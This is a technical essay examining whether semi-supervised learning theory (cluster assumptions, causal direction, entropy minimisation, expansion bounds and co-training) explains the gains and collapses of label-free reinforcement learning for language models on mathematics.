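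In two dimensions, 100 labelled and a million unlabelled examples give distances of 0.1 and 0.001, so unlabelled data help for a wide range of gaps. In ten dimensions the distances are 0.63 and 0.25, and the range has nearly closed. The guarantee also requires *m* to be much larger than $n^{2d}$, which is 100 million in the first case and $10^{40}$ in the second. Language models represent text with thousands of dimensions, so a theorem of this form offers them no practical assurance. (Expansion, a later condition, replaces distances between clusters with the size of neighbourhoods.)

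Unlabelled data can also do harm when the learner's model of the classes is wrong. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman et al., 2003) studied classifiers that describe each class by a probability distribution, such as a bell curve, and showed that unlabelled examples can raise the error where more labelled examples would lower it. If the chosen distributions don't fit the real classes, the parameters that best describe the inputs are not the ones that best separate the classes. With a large unlabelled set, the classifier is fitted mainly to describe the inputs, and adding more unlabelled examples doesn't remove the resulting bias.

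### When the question causes the answer

There is a more general reason to doubt that unlabelled questions can teach a model their answers. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the process that turns a cause into its effect is unrelated to the distribution of causes. For instance, cells splice genetic sequences by much the same mechanism whichever sequences a species has.

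Write *x* for the input and *y* for the label. If *x* causes *y*, then $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs, contains no information about $P(y\mid x)$, the rule a learner wants. More unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of $P(x)$ only, so semi-supervised learning is pointless. Prediction often runs the other way, from effect to cause. A person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so the label causes the input, and the distribution of images is a mixture with one component for each digit:

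$$P(x)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Clusters among the images then tend to correspond to digits. On this view, the cluster assumption is reasonable when labels cause inputs but has little support when inputs cause labels.

Schölkopf and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and test it on other researchers' results. In 26 standard datasets, self-training did not significantly improve results on the three where the inputs caused the label, but it helped on several where the label caused some inputs or both had a common cause. In a separate set of regression problems, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven where the target caused the inputs, with a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest a two-sided test can give with seven datasets. On the nine where the inputs caused the target, the p-value was 0.65. These groups contain few datasets, and the researchers sorted them by their own judgement.

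There is more evidence on language. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) collected published results on semi-supervised learning for language tasks. The average gain was 0.04 points in 55 cases where the input caused the label and 1.70 points in 50 cases where the label caused the input. The standard deviation in the first group was 4.23, so unlabelled data made a difference in many of those 55 cases, sometimes for the worse. The paper also reports a controlled test with English text and a simple letter-substitution cipher, with noise added to whichever side was chosen as the effect. Unlabelled data raised the translation score by 2 to 4 points when translating from cause to effect and by 38 points when translating from effect to cause.

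In question-answering data, either the question or the answer can come first. Jin and colleagues contrast Natural Questions, where people asked the questions before anyone looked for answers, with SQuAD, where annotators started with a passage and wrote questions about it. Mathematics problems are mostly like Natural Questions. The product of 17 and 24 doesn't depend on how often people ask for it, and a thousand unanswered multiplication problems contain no information about how to multiply. Problem setters do sometimes choose a neat answer first and work backwards, which makes neat answers more likely but doesn't solve any particular problem.

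Models trained by Zuo and colleagues improved a great deal at mathematics through label-free reinforcement learning, although the causal argument seems to predict that this should fail. The best explanation is that pretraining has already tied questions to answers. Because its training data included millions of questions with their solutions, a pretrained model starts with an estimate of $P(y\mid x)$. Label-free training samples answers from that estimate and strengthens some of them. This sharpening makes better use of what the model already contains and doesn't rely on inferring anything from the distribution of questions, so the causal argument's limit on what a learner can infer from inputs doesn't apply.

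The rules of arithmetic are the same in every textbook, so knowing more about which questions textbook authors ask doesn't help to answer them. It is therefore a weaker reply to say that Schölkopf and colleagues exempt cases where input and label have a common cause, and that a textbook's author is a common cause of its questions and answers.

One experiment by He and colleagues supports the view that the questions contribute little information. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem each, choosing six problems for which the response with the highest confidence reward was mostly wrong. The trained copies nevertheless solved two other problems that the model had initially got wrong. One question with a wrong pseudo-label can't have taught the model how to solve them, so the ability must have been there already. However, these were the same two problems on which training had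 corrected the model's answers in the experiment with 25 problems, so the researchers already knew that sharpening could fix them.

If this reply is right, it also implies a limit on label-free training. Where a model learned little in pretraining, there is no useful link between question and answer to strengthen, and the causal argument applies again. TTRL slightly worsened a mathematics model's performance on graduate-level science questions, which fits this prediction but is only one result.

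### From low density to low entropy

Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, turned low-density separation into an objective that a learner can optimise directly. For labelled examples *L* and unlabelled examples *U*, it can be written as

$$\max_\theta\;\sum_{i\in L}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{j\in U}H\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_j)\bigr),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

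The first term rewards correct predictions on labelled examples, and the second penalises the entropy *H* of predictions on unlabelled ones. With two classes, an example on the boundary has a probability of 0.5 for each class and an entropy of 0.69, while an example with a probability of 0.99 for one class has an entropy of 0.06. A boundary through a dense region has many high-entropy examples near it, so the penalty pushes the boundary towards a sparse region.

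For a single example, let *p* be the probability of one class and $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Reducing the entropy changes *z* in proportion to $z\,p(1-p)$. A probability of 0.5 doesn't change, one above 0.5 moves towards 1, and one below moves towards 0. The change in *z* is largest when *p* is about 0.82 or 0.18. Entropy minimisation therefore mostly strengthens moderate preferences and has little effect on examples where *p* is near 0.5.

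Rewarding confidence can do more than reinforce a model's existing guesses because all examples share one boundary, which the labelled examples hold in place. Grandvalet and Bengio found that the weight *λ* on the unlabelled data gives some protection when the cluster assumption is false, since a small *λ* lets the labels dominate. Confidence rewards for language models have no labelled term, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model only keeps the model close to its old behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

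### Four ways to reward confidence

Let $p_t$ be the model's probability distribution for the token at position *t*, $p_t(y_t)$ the probability of the token it chose, *T* the length of the response and *U* the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. He and colleagues compared the following rewards, along with a majority vote, by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, tuning the settings for each reward separately.

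| Reward | Formula | Used by | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | RLSC | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | $\frac1T\sum_t\log p_t(y_t)$ | EM-RL | Repetition |
| Negative average entropy | $-\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t)$ | EM-RL, RENT | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | $\frac1T\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$ | Intuitor | Slow decline |

Using sequence probability as the reward strongly encourages short answers. At an average probability of 0.9 per token, ten tokens have a joint probability of 35 per cent and a hundred tokens have one of 0.003 per cent, so leaving out the reasoning raises the reward more than improving it would.

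Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but creates an incentive to repeat. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, and the model then repeats itself for 300 easily predicted tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each. The average falls to 0.13, so the reward improves although the mathematics hasn't changed. He and colleagues suggest that average log-probability would probably remove the bias towards short answers, but in their comparison that reward led to repetition. The two averaged rewards fail in the same way because the expected value of $\log p_t(y_t)$, over the tokens the model might choose, is $-H(p_t)$.

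Self-certainty lasted longest among the confidence rewards. It declined gradually and didn't collapse within one pass through the data, much like the majority vote. He and colleagues explain this by its comparison with a uniform distribution, which makes it less aggressive than maximising probability directly. Its formula at a single position, for a vocabulary of *V* tokens, shows how:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p)=-\frac1V\sum_{v}\log\bigl(V\,p(v)\bigr)$$

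Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends mostly on how low the model's probabilities for unlikely tokens are. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a self-certainty of 2.1. A model split almost evenly between two tokens, with 0.0001 for each of the others, has a self-certainty of 3.6, although its entropy is four times as high. Self-certainty can therefore be high while the model is undecided between two continuations. This leaves room for exploration but makes self-certainty an odd measure of confidence in an answer.

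These failures depend on more than the formula. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on self-certainty and on both averaged rewards. For some combinations of model and reward, training ended with responses suddenly getting shorter, even though all three rewards average over length.

### Better formatting first, worse reasoning later

Zhang and colleagues trained on 7,500 competition problems and found that accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then declined. To find out why, they sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH-500 by whether they were correct and whether they were in the required format.

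| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A grader that requires the right format would record a gain of 28 problems by step 20. The total number of right answers fell by two over the same period, so the whole gain came from presentation. By step 40 the model had lost 28 more right answers, and the recorded score was back where it started. (The paper's text puts the final total at 235, but that is the number of wrong answers.)

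TTRL's gains on easy problems probably had the same source. Confidence training makes responses shorter and more regular, which quickly fixes problems with presentation. After that, it can do little except make the model more certain of its own reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the later losses to fewer transitional words, such as "but", "wait" and "because". These words often come where the model is uncertain what to write next, so a reward for low entropy discourages them, and the model reconsiders its first idea less often. Their share of the text fell in all four models the researchers examined. In Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 5.4 to 3.4 per cent over 80 steps. But the timing fits this explanation poorly in Qwen2.5-3B, the model with detailed counts. There, the share fell from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent in the first 20 steps, when almost no right answers disappeared, and only to 0.3 per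 cent in the next 20, when 28 disappeared. Less frequent reconsideration may contribute to the decline, but these figures don't show that it is the cause.

Zhang and colleagues also blended a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which had already learned to follow a required format. Blends with at most 15 per cent of the tuned model improved under self-certainty training, while the 20 per cent blend and the fully tuned model hardly improved. They conclude that training needs high initial entropy. The blends that improved did start with higher entropy, but they probably also had more formatting left to learn, so either difference could explain the improvement.

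### Does confidence mark correct reasoning?

GRPO compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt, so a confidence reward must rank correct attempts at a problem above wrong ones, and must keep doing so during training. Calibration does not ensure this. A model is calibrated if, for instance, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Suppose a model is right in 60 per cent of its attempts at every problem and 60 per cent confident in each attempt. It is perfectly calibrated, but all its confidence rewards are equal, so it learns nothing. A very overconfident model would learn well if its correct rollouts always scored slightly higher than its wrong ones.

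The ranking is often useful before training, as Huang and colleagues found when they selected the most probable of several responses. But training on the same score, unlike selecting responses with it, changes both the model and what the score means.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor's self-certainty reward. All three models improved at first and then declined to varying degrees. In the Llama and Qwen3 runs for which the paper reports both measures, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero. These averages don't show how often confident answers were right at each stage, but once accuracy reached zero, answers at every level of confidence were wrong.

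Zhang and colleagues suggested that models with strong knowledge of a subject avoid this damage, because their Qwen2.5-Math model kept improving. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B later declined in the runs of Lu and colleagues, which makes it more likely that such knowledge only delays the damage.

The results also depend on which tokens the reward measures. Lu and colleagues ranked the tokens of each response by self-certainty and rewarded only one part of the ranking at a time. Rewarding the most certain tenth produced fast gains and then a steep decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement and ended at about 60 per cent accuracy. The most certain tokens are probably routine ones, such as the rest of a word or a number copied from the line above, and greater certainty about them is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Averaging over the whole response mixes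 them with the few tokens where the solution could go wrong.

On reasoning tasks, confidence is a good enough sign of correctness to choose between responses and guide a short period of training, but not to maximise indefinitely, at least for the small models in these experiments. With the best checkpoint of each run, Intuitor raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B over 12 benchmarks from 24.0 to 34.5 per cent, close to the 36.1 per cent that GRPO reached with gold rewards. It raised the Llama model's average by only 0.2 points, against 2.9 with gold rewards. Lu and colleagues chose those checkpoints by their accuracy on validation problems with known answers, so even the Qwen result depended on labels to decide when to stop training.

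## Expansion: how correct labels can overrule wrong neighbours

Theorems about clusters need a gap wide enough to detect from unlabelled examples, and in high dimensions detecting it takes an impossible number of them. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) replaces the gap with a condition on neighbourhoods. If every small group of examples has many neighbours in its own class, and the classifier must give neighbours the same label, then correct pseudo-labels can override the wrong ones near them.

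### Neighbourhoods, expansion and separation

For an input *x*, let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contain every input within a small distance of some altered copy of *x*, such as a cropped photograph. Two inputs are neighbours if these sets overlap, and the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(V)$ of a group *V* contains all the neighbours of its members. A class *i*, whose inputs have the distribution $P_i$, satisfies (*a*, *c*)-expansion if

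$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V))\;\ge\;\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}\quad\text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V)\le a$$

With *a* = 0.25 and *c* = 5, for instance, any group that makes up 10 per cent of the class has a neighbourhood that covers at least half the class.

The consistency loss of a classifier *G* is the share of inputs for which its prediction changes somewhere in $\mathcal{B}(x)$:

$$R(G)=\Pr_x\bigl(\exists\,x'\in\mathcal{B}(x):\;G(x')\neq G(x)\bigr)$$

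The separation error *μ* is the same loss computed for the true labels. It is zero if no alteration turns a picture of one class into a picture of another.

Expansion is a property of the whole distribution rather than the training set, in which any two images are usually far apart. Wei and colleagues illustrated this by searching everything that BigGAN, an image generator, could produce. They found correctly classified neighbours for misclassified images, while the nearest of 100,000 sampled training images were much further away. A neural network can exploit neighbours it never sees because it generalises beyond its examples. If a network can separate the classes by a wide margin, the number of unlabelled examples it needs grows only polynomially with the dimension, rather than exponentially, as in the theorem of Singh and colleagues.

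### The bound on the student's error

Let $G_{\mathrm{pl}}$ be the pseudo-labeller and $\bar a$ the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. The theorem requires $\bar a$ to be below one third, and every group up to that size to expand by a factor $\bar c$ above 3. It then sets $c=\min\{1/\bar a,\,\bar c\}$. The student is the classifier that minimises

$$\frac{c+1}{c-1}\,L(G,G_{\mathrm{pl}})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,R(G)$$

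where *L* is the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the pseudo-labels. Its true error is at most

$$\mathrm{Err}(G)\;\le\;\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(G_{\mathrm{pl}})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

Suppose the pseudo-labeller is wrong on 20 per cent of all inputs and 25 per cent of those in its worst class, with an expansion factor of 5 and *μ* = 0.01. Then *c* is the smaller of 4 and 5, and the bound is 0.133 + 0.027 = 0.16. This guarantees that self-training lowers the error from 20 per cent to 16 per cent or less. Stronger expansion wouldn't improve the guarantee, because the worst class caps *c* at 4. If the error in the worst class were 40 per cent, there would be no guarantee, however strong the expansion.

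The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the classes overlap very little. If *e* is the pseudo-labeller's error, the bound is lower than *e* only when *μ* is below $e(c-3)/2c$, which is 2.5 per cent in the example. Since the worst class is at least as bad as the average, *c* can't exceed 1/*e*, so *μ* must be below $e(1-3e)/2$. This expression is largest at *e* = 1/6, where it equals 1/24, so *μ* must be below about 4.2 per cent whatever the other numbers are.

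### Why a wrong label is expensive to keep

The proof counts how many pseudo-labels the student's labels differ from, and compares that with the count for the true labels. Suppose a class has 100 examples, 20 of them with wrong pseudo-labels, and *c* is 4. The student always gives neighbours the same label, and it copies 10 of the 20 wrong labels. By expansion, the neighbourhood of those 10 examples contains at least 40 examples of the class. At most 20 of the 40 have wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 20 have correct ones, and the student must get these wrong too because it labels them the same as their neighbours. It therefore differs from at least 30 pseudo-labels, made up of at least 20 correct ones and the 10 wrong ones it didn't copy. The true labels differ from only 20, so they fit the pseudo-labels better than the student's labels do.

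The same contradiction arises whenever the student copies more than *e*/(*c* − 1) errors, which is 6.7 examples here. A similar counting argument gives the same limit for new errors, and adding the two limits gives the factor 2/(*c* − 1). The term with *μ* accounts for neighbours that belong to different classes.

Consistency alone would be useless, because a classifier that predicts one class for everything is perfectly consistent. Wei and colleagues also study learning with no pseudo-labels, and there they require the share of inputs assigned to each class to exceed $\max\{2/(c-1),\,2\}\,R(G)$. A constant classifier fails this test because its consistency loss and its share for every other class are both zero. For classifiers that pass, the error is at most $\max\{c/(c-1),\,2\}\,\mu$, up to a renaming of the classes, provided that groups of up to half a class expand by a factor $c > 1$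 and the rarest true class has a probability above $\max\{2/(c-1),\,2\}\,\mu$.

Pseudo-labels make the ban on constant classifiers unnecessary, because a constant classifier disagrees with most of them. TTRL sets no minimum frequency for an answer, and its labels change with the model, so neither safeguard stops the model from giving the same answer to every question.

### Students that cannot copy their teacher

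Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extended the theory to a strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels. Wei and colleagues penalise a student for any neighbour on which its prediction changes. The newer theorems need most inputs to have the same label only as most of their neighbours. They also require expansion only for the groups of inputs that the student's possible mistakes define, which makes it possible to estimate expansion from data. (Checking every possible group exactly is computationally intractable.)

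Their expansion factor has a different scale. It compares a group's share of the correctly labelled examples with its neighbours' share of the wrongly labelled ones, so a value below 1 can still be useful.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The teacher labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model, and paraphrases served as neighbours.

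| True class | Measured expansion | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the teacher on the class with high expansion but not on the other, as the bounds predicted. Two classes in one dataset are little evidence, but few studies of self-training measure expansion.

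The choice of student matters as much as the data. A student that only counts words could learn to look for "incredible" and "horrible", and would then copy every mistake the teacher made. In label-free reinforcement learning, the student starts out identical to the teacher, so it can already reproduce the teacher's labels. TTRL also has no consistency term, so any pressure to treat related problems alike has to come from how the network generalises.

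*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this work and suggests where expansion could come from. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model knows, and a hard one, which it doesn't. Correct labels on these examples teach the strong model the hard pattern, which it can then use to fix wrong labels on examples that contain only the hard pattern. In mathematics, an example with both patterns might be a problem that a model can solve either by listing all the cases or by using a general formula. Even if most rollouts behind the majority answer listed the cases, those that reached the same answer with the formula would also be rewarded, and the formula would help on problems with too many cases to list. This could explain how TTRL corrects some answers that its first vote got wrong, though the theorem covers only classifiers.

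### Which problems are neighbours?

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after cropping. The nearest equivalent for a mathematics problem is a paraphrase. For example, "Work out 17 × 24 − 9 × 12" and "Subtract nine twelves from seventeen twenty-fours" both have the answer 300. Changing the 12 to 13 edits only one character but changes the answer to 291. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) also distinguishes changes of presentation from changes of number, which alter the mathematical constraints.

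Similar wording is therefore a bad definition of a neighbour, as *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows. Twelve PhD students edited 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection as little as possible while changing the answer. "Simple" edits left the solution method intact, while "hard" edits made it fail. The researchers then used text embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, to search for each edited problem's original among all 279. The original almost always came first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.995 for simple edits and 0.986 for hard ones, where 1 means first every time. If similar text makes two problems neighbours, each of these problems has a neighbour with a different answer. Similar edits are possible for almost any problem with numbers in it, so *μ* would be close to 1, far above the theorem's limit of 0.042.

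Enforcing agreement between such problems would do harm. Huang, Guo and colleagues found that models failed the hard version of 20 to 47 per cent of the problems, depending on the model, despite solving the original or the simple version. Copying the answer from the version the model solved would only replace one wrong answer with another, even though the two versions look like neighbours.

Models sometimes replace a hard problem with an easier one without being prompted to. In one original problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard version also fixes the order in which the three speak and requires each to sit next to the following speaker, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, answered the hard version correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten wrong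 attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

An edit can also make a problem unanswerable. In the "critical thinking" category of the English benchmark GSM-Plus, problems are missing a fact needed to solve them. Six models scored 6.6 to 31.8 per cent on this category in *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a Bangla benchmark with the same categories, while the best score on "problem understanding", the category for rewordings, was 89.8 per cent. A model that overlooks missing facts is poor at checking whether its own rewording has preserved a problem.

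### Do wrong answers have correctly answered neighbours?

When neighbours are faithful rewordings, separation is no longer the difficulty, and the question is whether errors depend on wording. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 677 pairs of school-level problems from GSM8K. Each pair contained an original problem and a variant with different names or a different number format, such as "60 percent" for "60%". Qwen2.5-7B solved the original but not the variant in 28.8 per cent of pairs, Llama-3-8B in 33.5 per cent and Mistral-7B in 45.1 per cent.

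Each of these failures is an error with a correctly answered neighbour. Expansion depends on what share of all errors these failures make up, and Han and colleagues don't report how often both versions were wrong. If Qwen2.5-7B solved three quarters of the originals, both versions were wrong in at most 25 per cent of pairs, and more than half of its errors on the variants had a correct neighbour. The failure rates may be inflated, however. Changes of number format caused about twice as many failures as changes of name, and some of these may be grading errors, since a program that checks for "60" might reject "60 percent".

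*Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that several models kept a right answer more often than a wrong one when a question was reworded. This is encouraging, but a wrong answer that changes may become a different wrong answer. Expansion also has to hold for every group of errors that the theorem covers, not just on average. Misconceptions that survive any rewording form a group with no correct neighbours, and these are the errors that produce a wrong majority.

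### Voting across rewordings

Self-Harmony turns the idea into a training method. The model answers a question, then rewrites it and answers its own version. Let $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ be the shares of answer *a* among the two sets of rollouts. The pseudo-label is the answer with the largest harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}$$

Suppose the wrong answer 290 gets 60 per cent of the votes on the original wording and 5 per cent on the new one, while 300 gets 30 per cent on both. Pooling the votes makes 290 the winner, but 300 wins under the harmonic mean, with 0.30 against 0.09. If the mistake survives rewording and 290 gets 30 per cent on the new version, its harmonic mean is 0.40 and it wins. Wang and colleagues derive the harmonic mean from an objective that rewards support for an answer and penalises its dependence on wording. It follows only when the penalty has a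 weight of 2. A weight of 1 gives the geometric mean, and 0 gives the ordinary average.

On MATH-500, Self-Harmony raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's accuracy from 42.7 to 69.6 per cent, while majority voting with the same number of rollouts reached 64.6. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the scores were closer, at 80.0 and 79.0. Across five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks, Self-Harmony came first or joint first in 28 of 30 comparisons. The voting rule explains a modest part of this. When Wang and colleagues kept the rewordings but used majority votes, accuracy fell by 1.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for the 8-billion one.

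They also checked whether the rewordings preserved the problems, by giving stronger models 200 problems in both original and reworded form. GPT-4o solved 98.4 per cent of the originals but only 87.3 per cent of the rewordings, and its two answers agreed in 88.7 per cent of cases. One faulty rewording replaced the minimum of (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), which is 16, with the minimum of *S* × 1/*S*, which is always 1. If every disagreement came from a faulty rewording, *μ* would be about 11 per cent, far above the theorem's limit of 4.2. Some rewordings may have been faithful but harder, which would make this estimate too high. It could also be too low, because *μ* includes every problem with any rewording that changes the answer, and the test tried only one rewording of each.

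Correcting confident errors would be the most direct evidence for expansion. Wang and colleagues report results on problems where, by their description, a wrong answer had won more than half the votes. Without any training, the 4-billion-parameter model's harmonic mean over 32 rollouts was right on 78.5 per cent of them, compared with 75.8 per cent for a majority vote. But a new majority vote should fail on nearly all such problems, so the set can't match its description, and the result doesn't show that rewording corrects confident errors.

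TTVS, the method of Bai and colleagues, generates several rewordings of each question and trains on them in two ways. One takes a separate majority vote for each wording. The other pools rollouts from all the wordings and rewards agreement with a single joint answer. For Qwen3-4B, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, 32 rollouts | 85.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
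| TTVS, joint vote only | 86.4 | 62.6 | 43.9 |
| TTRL, 64 rollouts | 86.9 | 65.5 | 45.0 |
| TTVS, separate votes only | 88.4 | 69.8 | 46.6 |
| TTVS, both | 90.3 | 71.1 | 48.0 |

Only the joint vote enforces agreement between neighbours, and used alone it improved the model less than doubling TTRL's rollouts did. Voting separately on each wording helped much more, even though it allows different wordings to get different answers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more, and more varied, training questions.

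TTVS also shows the model the pseudo-label while the model rewords the question, and afterwards checks only the length of the rewordings. If the label is wrong, the model may change the question to fit it, and the rewordings would then be neighbours that support the error.

Both methods use expansion, but neither paper reports a test of it. A test would take problems with known answers, select those where the model's majority answer is wrong, and count how many of their verified rewordings the model answers correctly.

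### From fixed classes to open answers

Even with perfect rewordings, the theorem of Wei and colleagues doesn't apply to open answers. If each answer is a class, the class "300" consists of unrelated problems, each with its own rewordings. A group *V* made up of one problem and all its rewordings has no neighbours outside itself, so it expands by a factor of exactly 1, but the theorem requires more than 3. The condition could hold only if no class contained more than a few problems. The version without pseudo-labels is no better suited to open answers. With 500 possible answers, the rarest has a probability of at most 0.2 per cent, so *μ* would have to be below 0.1 per cent.

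Each problem could instead be a class of its own, with its rewordings as members. Expansion is then plausible, but the theorem requires that fewer than a third of each problem's rewordings have wrong labels (Lang and colleagues raise this limit only to one half). A majority vote among those labels would already give the right answer to every problem. So the theorem covers mistakes that depend on wording, but not problems the model gets wrong however they are phrased.

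A looser consistency test would let the answer change in a known way. For example, replacing 12 with 13 in the example lowers the correct answer by 9. But a model that always computes 17 × 24 as 398 would still pass, because it gives 290 for the first version and 281 for the second. Working out how the answer should change also requires some of the knowledge that the test is meant to check.

Finally, the proof depends on pseudo-labels staying fixed while the student learns. A student that extends an error to neighbouring problems is then penalised for disagreeing with their correct labels. In TTRL, the updated model generates the next labels by majority vote, so once the error becomes the majority answer on those problems too, the student is no longer penalised for it.

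## Co-training: when two views make independent mistakes

A model trained on labels from its own votes has no outside check on its mistakes. In co-training, a form of self-training, two learners label examples for each other, each using different information about the example. Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced the method in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* and proved that it works if the two learners' mistakes are independent in a particular sense.

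### Two views of a web page

Suppose a program has to find the home pages of courses on a university's website. One learner uses only the words on a page, and the other uses only the words in links that point to it. Each set of words is a view, a description that would be enough to predict the page's label given enough labelled data. This means that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that $f_1(x_1)=f_2(x_2)=y$ for every example with views $x_1$ and $x_2$ and label $y$.

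The theorem also requires the views to be independent given the label:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid y)=P(x_1\mid y)\,P(x_2\mid y)$$

Among course pages, the words on a page must be statistically independent of the words in the links that point to it, and the same must hold among all other pages.

If both conditions hold, a weak first predictor is enough. It can be a crude rule that uses one view to mark some examples as positive, as long as the marked examples are not too rare and are noticeably more likely to be positive than the average example. A learning algorithm that tolerates random label errors can then learn an accurate classifier on the other view from unlabelled examples alone.

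### How independence turns errors into noise

In Blum and Mitchell's data, 22 per cent of pages were course pages. Suppose the word "handouts" appears on 10 per cent of all pages, and 60 per cent of those are course pages. A rule that labels every page containing the word as a course page finds 27 per cent of the course pages and mislabels 5 per cent of the others. Its overall error is 20 per cent, only slightly better than the 22 per cent from labelling no pages as course pages.

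The link learner now treats the rule's output as labels. Independence means that whether a course page contains "handouts" is unrelated to the wording of its links. Any phrase that occurs only in links to course pages therefore gets a positive label 27 per cent of the time, and any phrase that occurs only in links to other pages gets one 5 per cent of the time. With enough pages, the learner can distinguish these two rates and classify nearly every link correctly, even though the rule mislabelled most course pages.

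The proof generalises this. Let *p* be the share of positive examples, *c* the share that the rule marks, and *q* the share of marked examples that are positive. If *α* is the rule's error rate on positive examples and *β* its error rate on negative ones, then

$$\alpha+\beta=1-\frac{c\,(q-p)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

The labels are useful whenever this sum is below 1, which is the case if *q* is larger than *p*. In the example, the sum is 0.78.

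Now suppose that graduate seminars rarely have handouts, and that links to them usually contain the word "seminar". Links with that word would get few positive labels, so the link learner would learn to classify seminars as non-courses. More unlabelled pages would only reinforce this error, because the rule's mistakes now correlate with the words in the links.

Blum and Mitchell note that their theorem also shows why independence is "not really so plausible after all". If the views were independent, the unlabelled pages would almost determine the classes by themselves. The only ways to divide the pages so that both views always agree would be the correct division, the same division with the labels swapped, and putting every page in one class.

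They nevertheless tried the method on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, starting with 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier added the page it most confidently took for a course page and the three it most confidently took for other pages. The average error rates over five random splits, in per cent, were:

| Training | Page words | Link words | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
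| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Co-training | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

The link classifier improved very little. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words, which would mean this view was not sufficient.

### Weaker conditions

The theorem doesn't provide a way to check a trained classifier. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, derived one from how often the two classifiers agree on unlabelled data. With a very large sample, let *d* be the share of examples on which the first classifier disagrees, among those to which the second gives a particular label. If *d* is below one half for every label, the first classifier's error on the corresponding class is at most

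$$\frac{d}{1-2d}$$

A disagreement rate of 5 per cent limits the error to 5.6 per cent, and a rate of 20 per cent limits it to 33 per cent. The reason is that, under independence, the views have only the label in common, so classifiers that often agree must both be tracking it. True labels are necessary only to find out which class is which, since two classifiers that both swap the classes agree just as often. (The full theorem also covers classifiers that give no answer on some examples.)

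Label-free reinforcement learning needs this kind of guarantee because it can measure only agreement. But the bound still assumes that the two views are independent given the label. Two copies of the same bad classifier violate this assumption, and because they never disagree, the formula would put their error at zero.

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, argued that real data usually violate this assumption and proposed a weaker one. Take any set $S_1$ of values of the first view and any set $S_2$ of values of the second. Within a class, the condition requires

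$$P(S_2\mid S_1)\;\ge\;\alpha\,P(S_2)$$

for some fixed *α* above zero. If *α* is one half and seminars make up 20 per cent of course pages, they must make up at least 10 per cent of the course pages that the first learner marks. No kind of example can then be missing from the second learner's training set. If the second learner fails on 2 per cent of the marked course pages, it fails on at most 4 per cent of all course pages.

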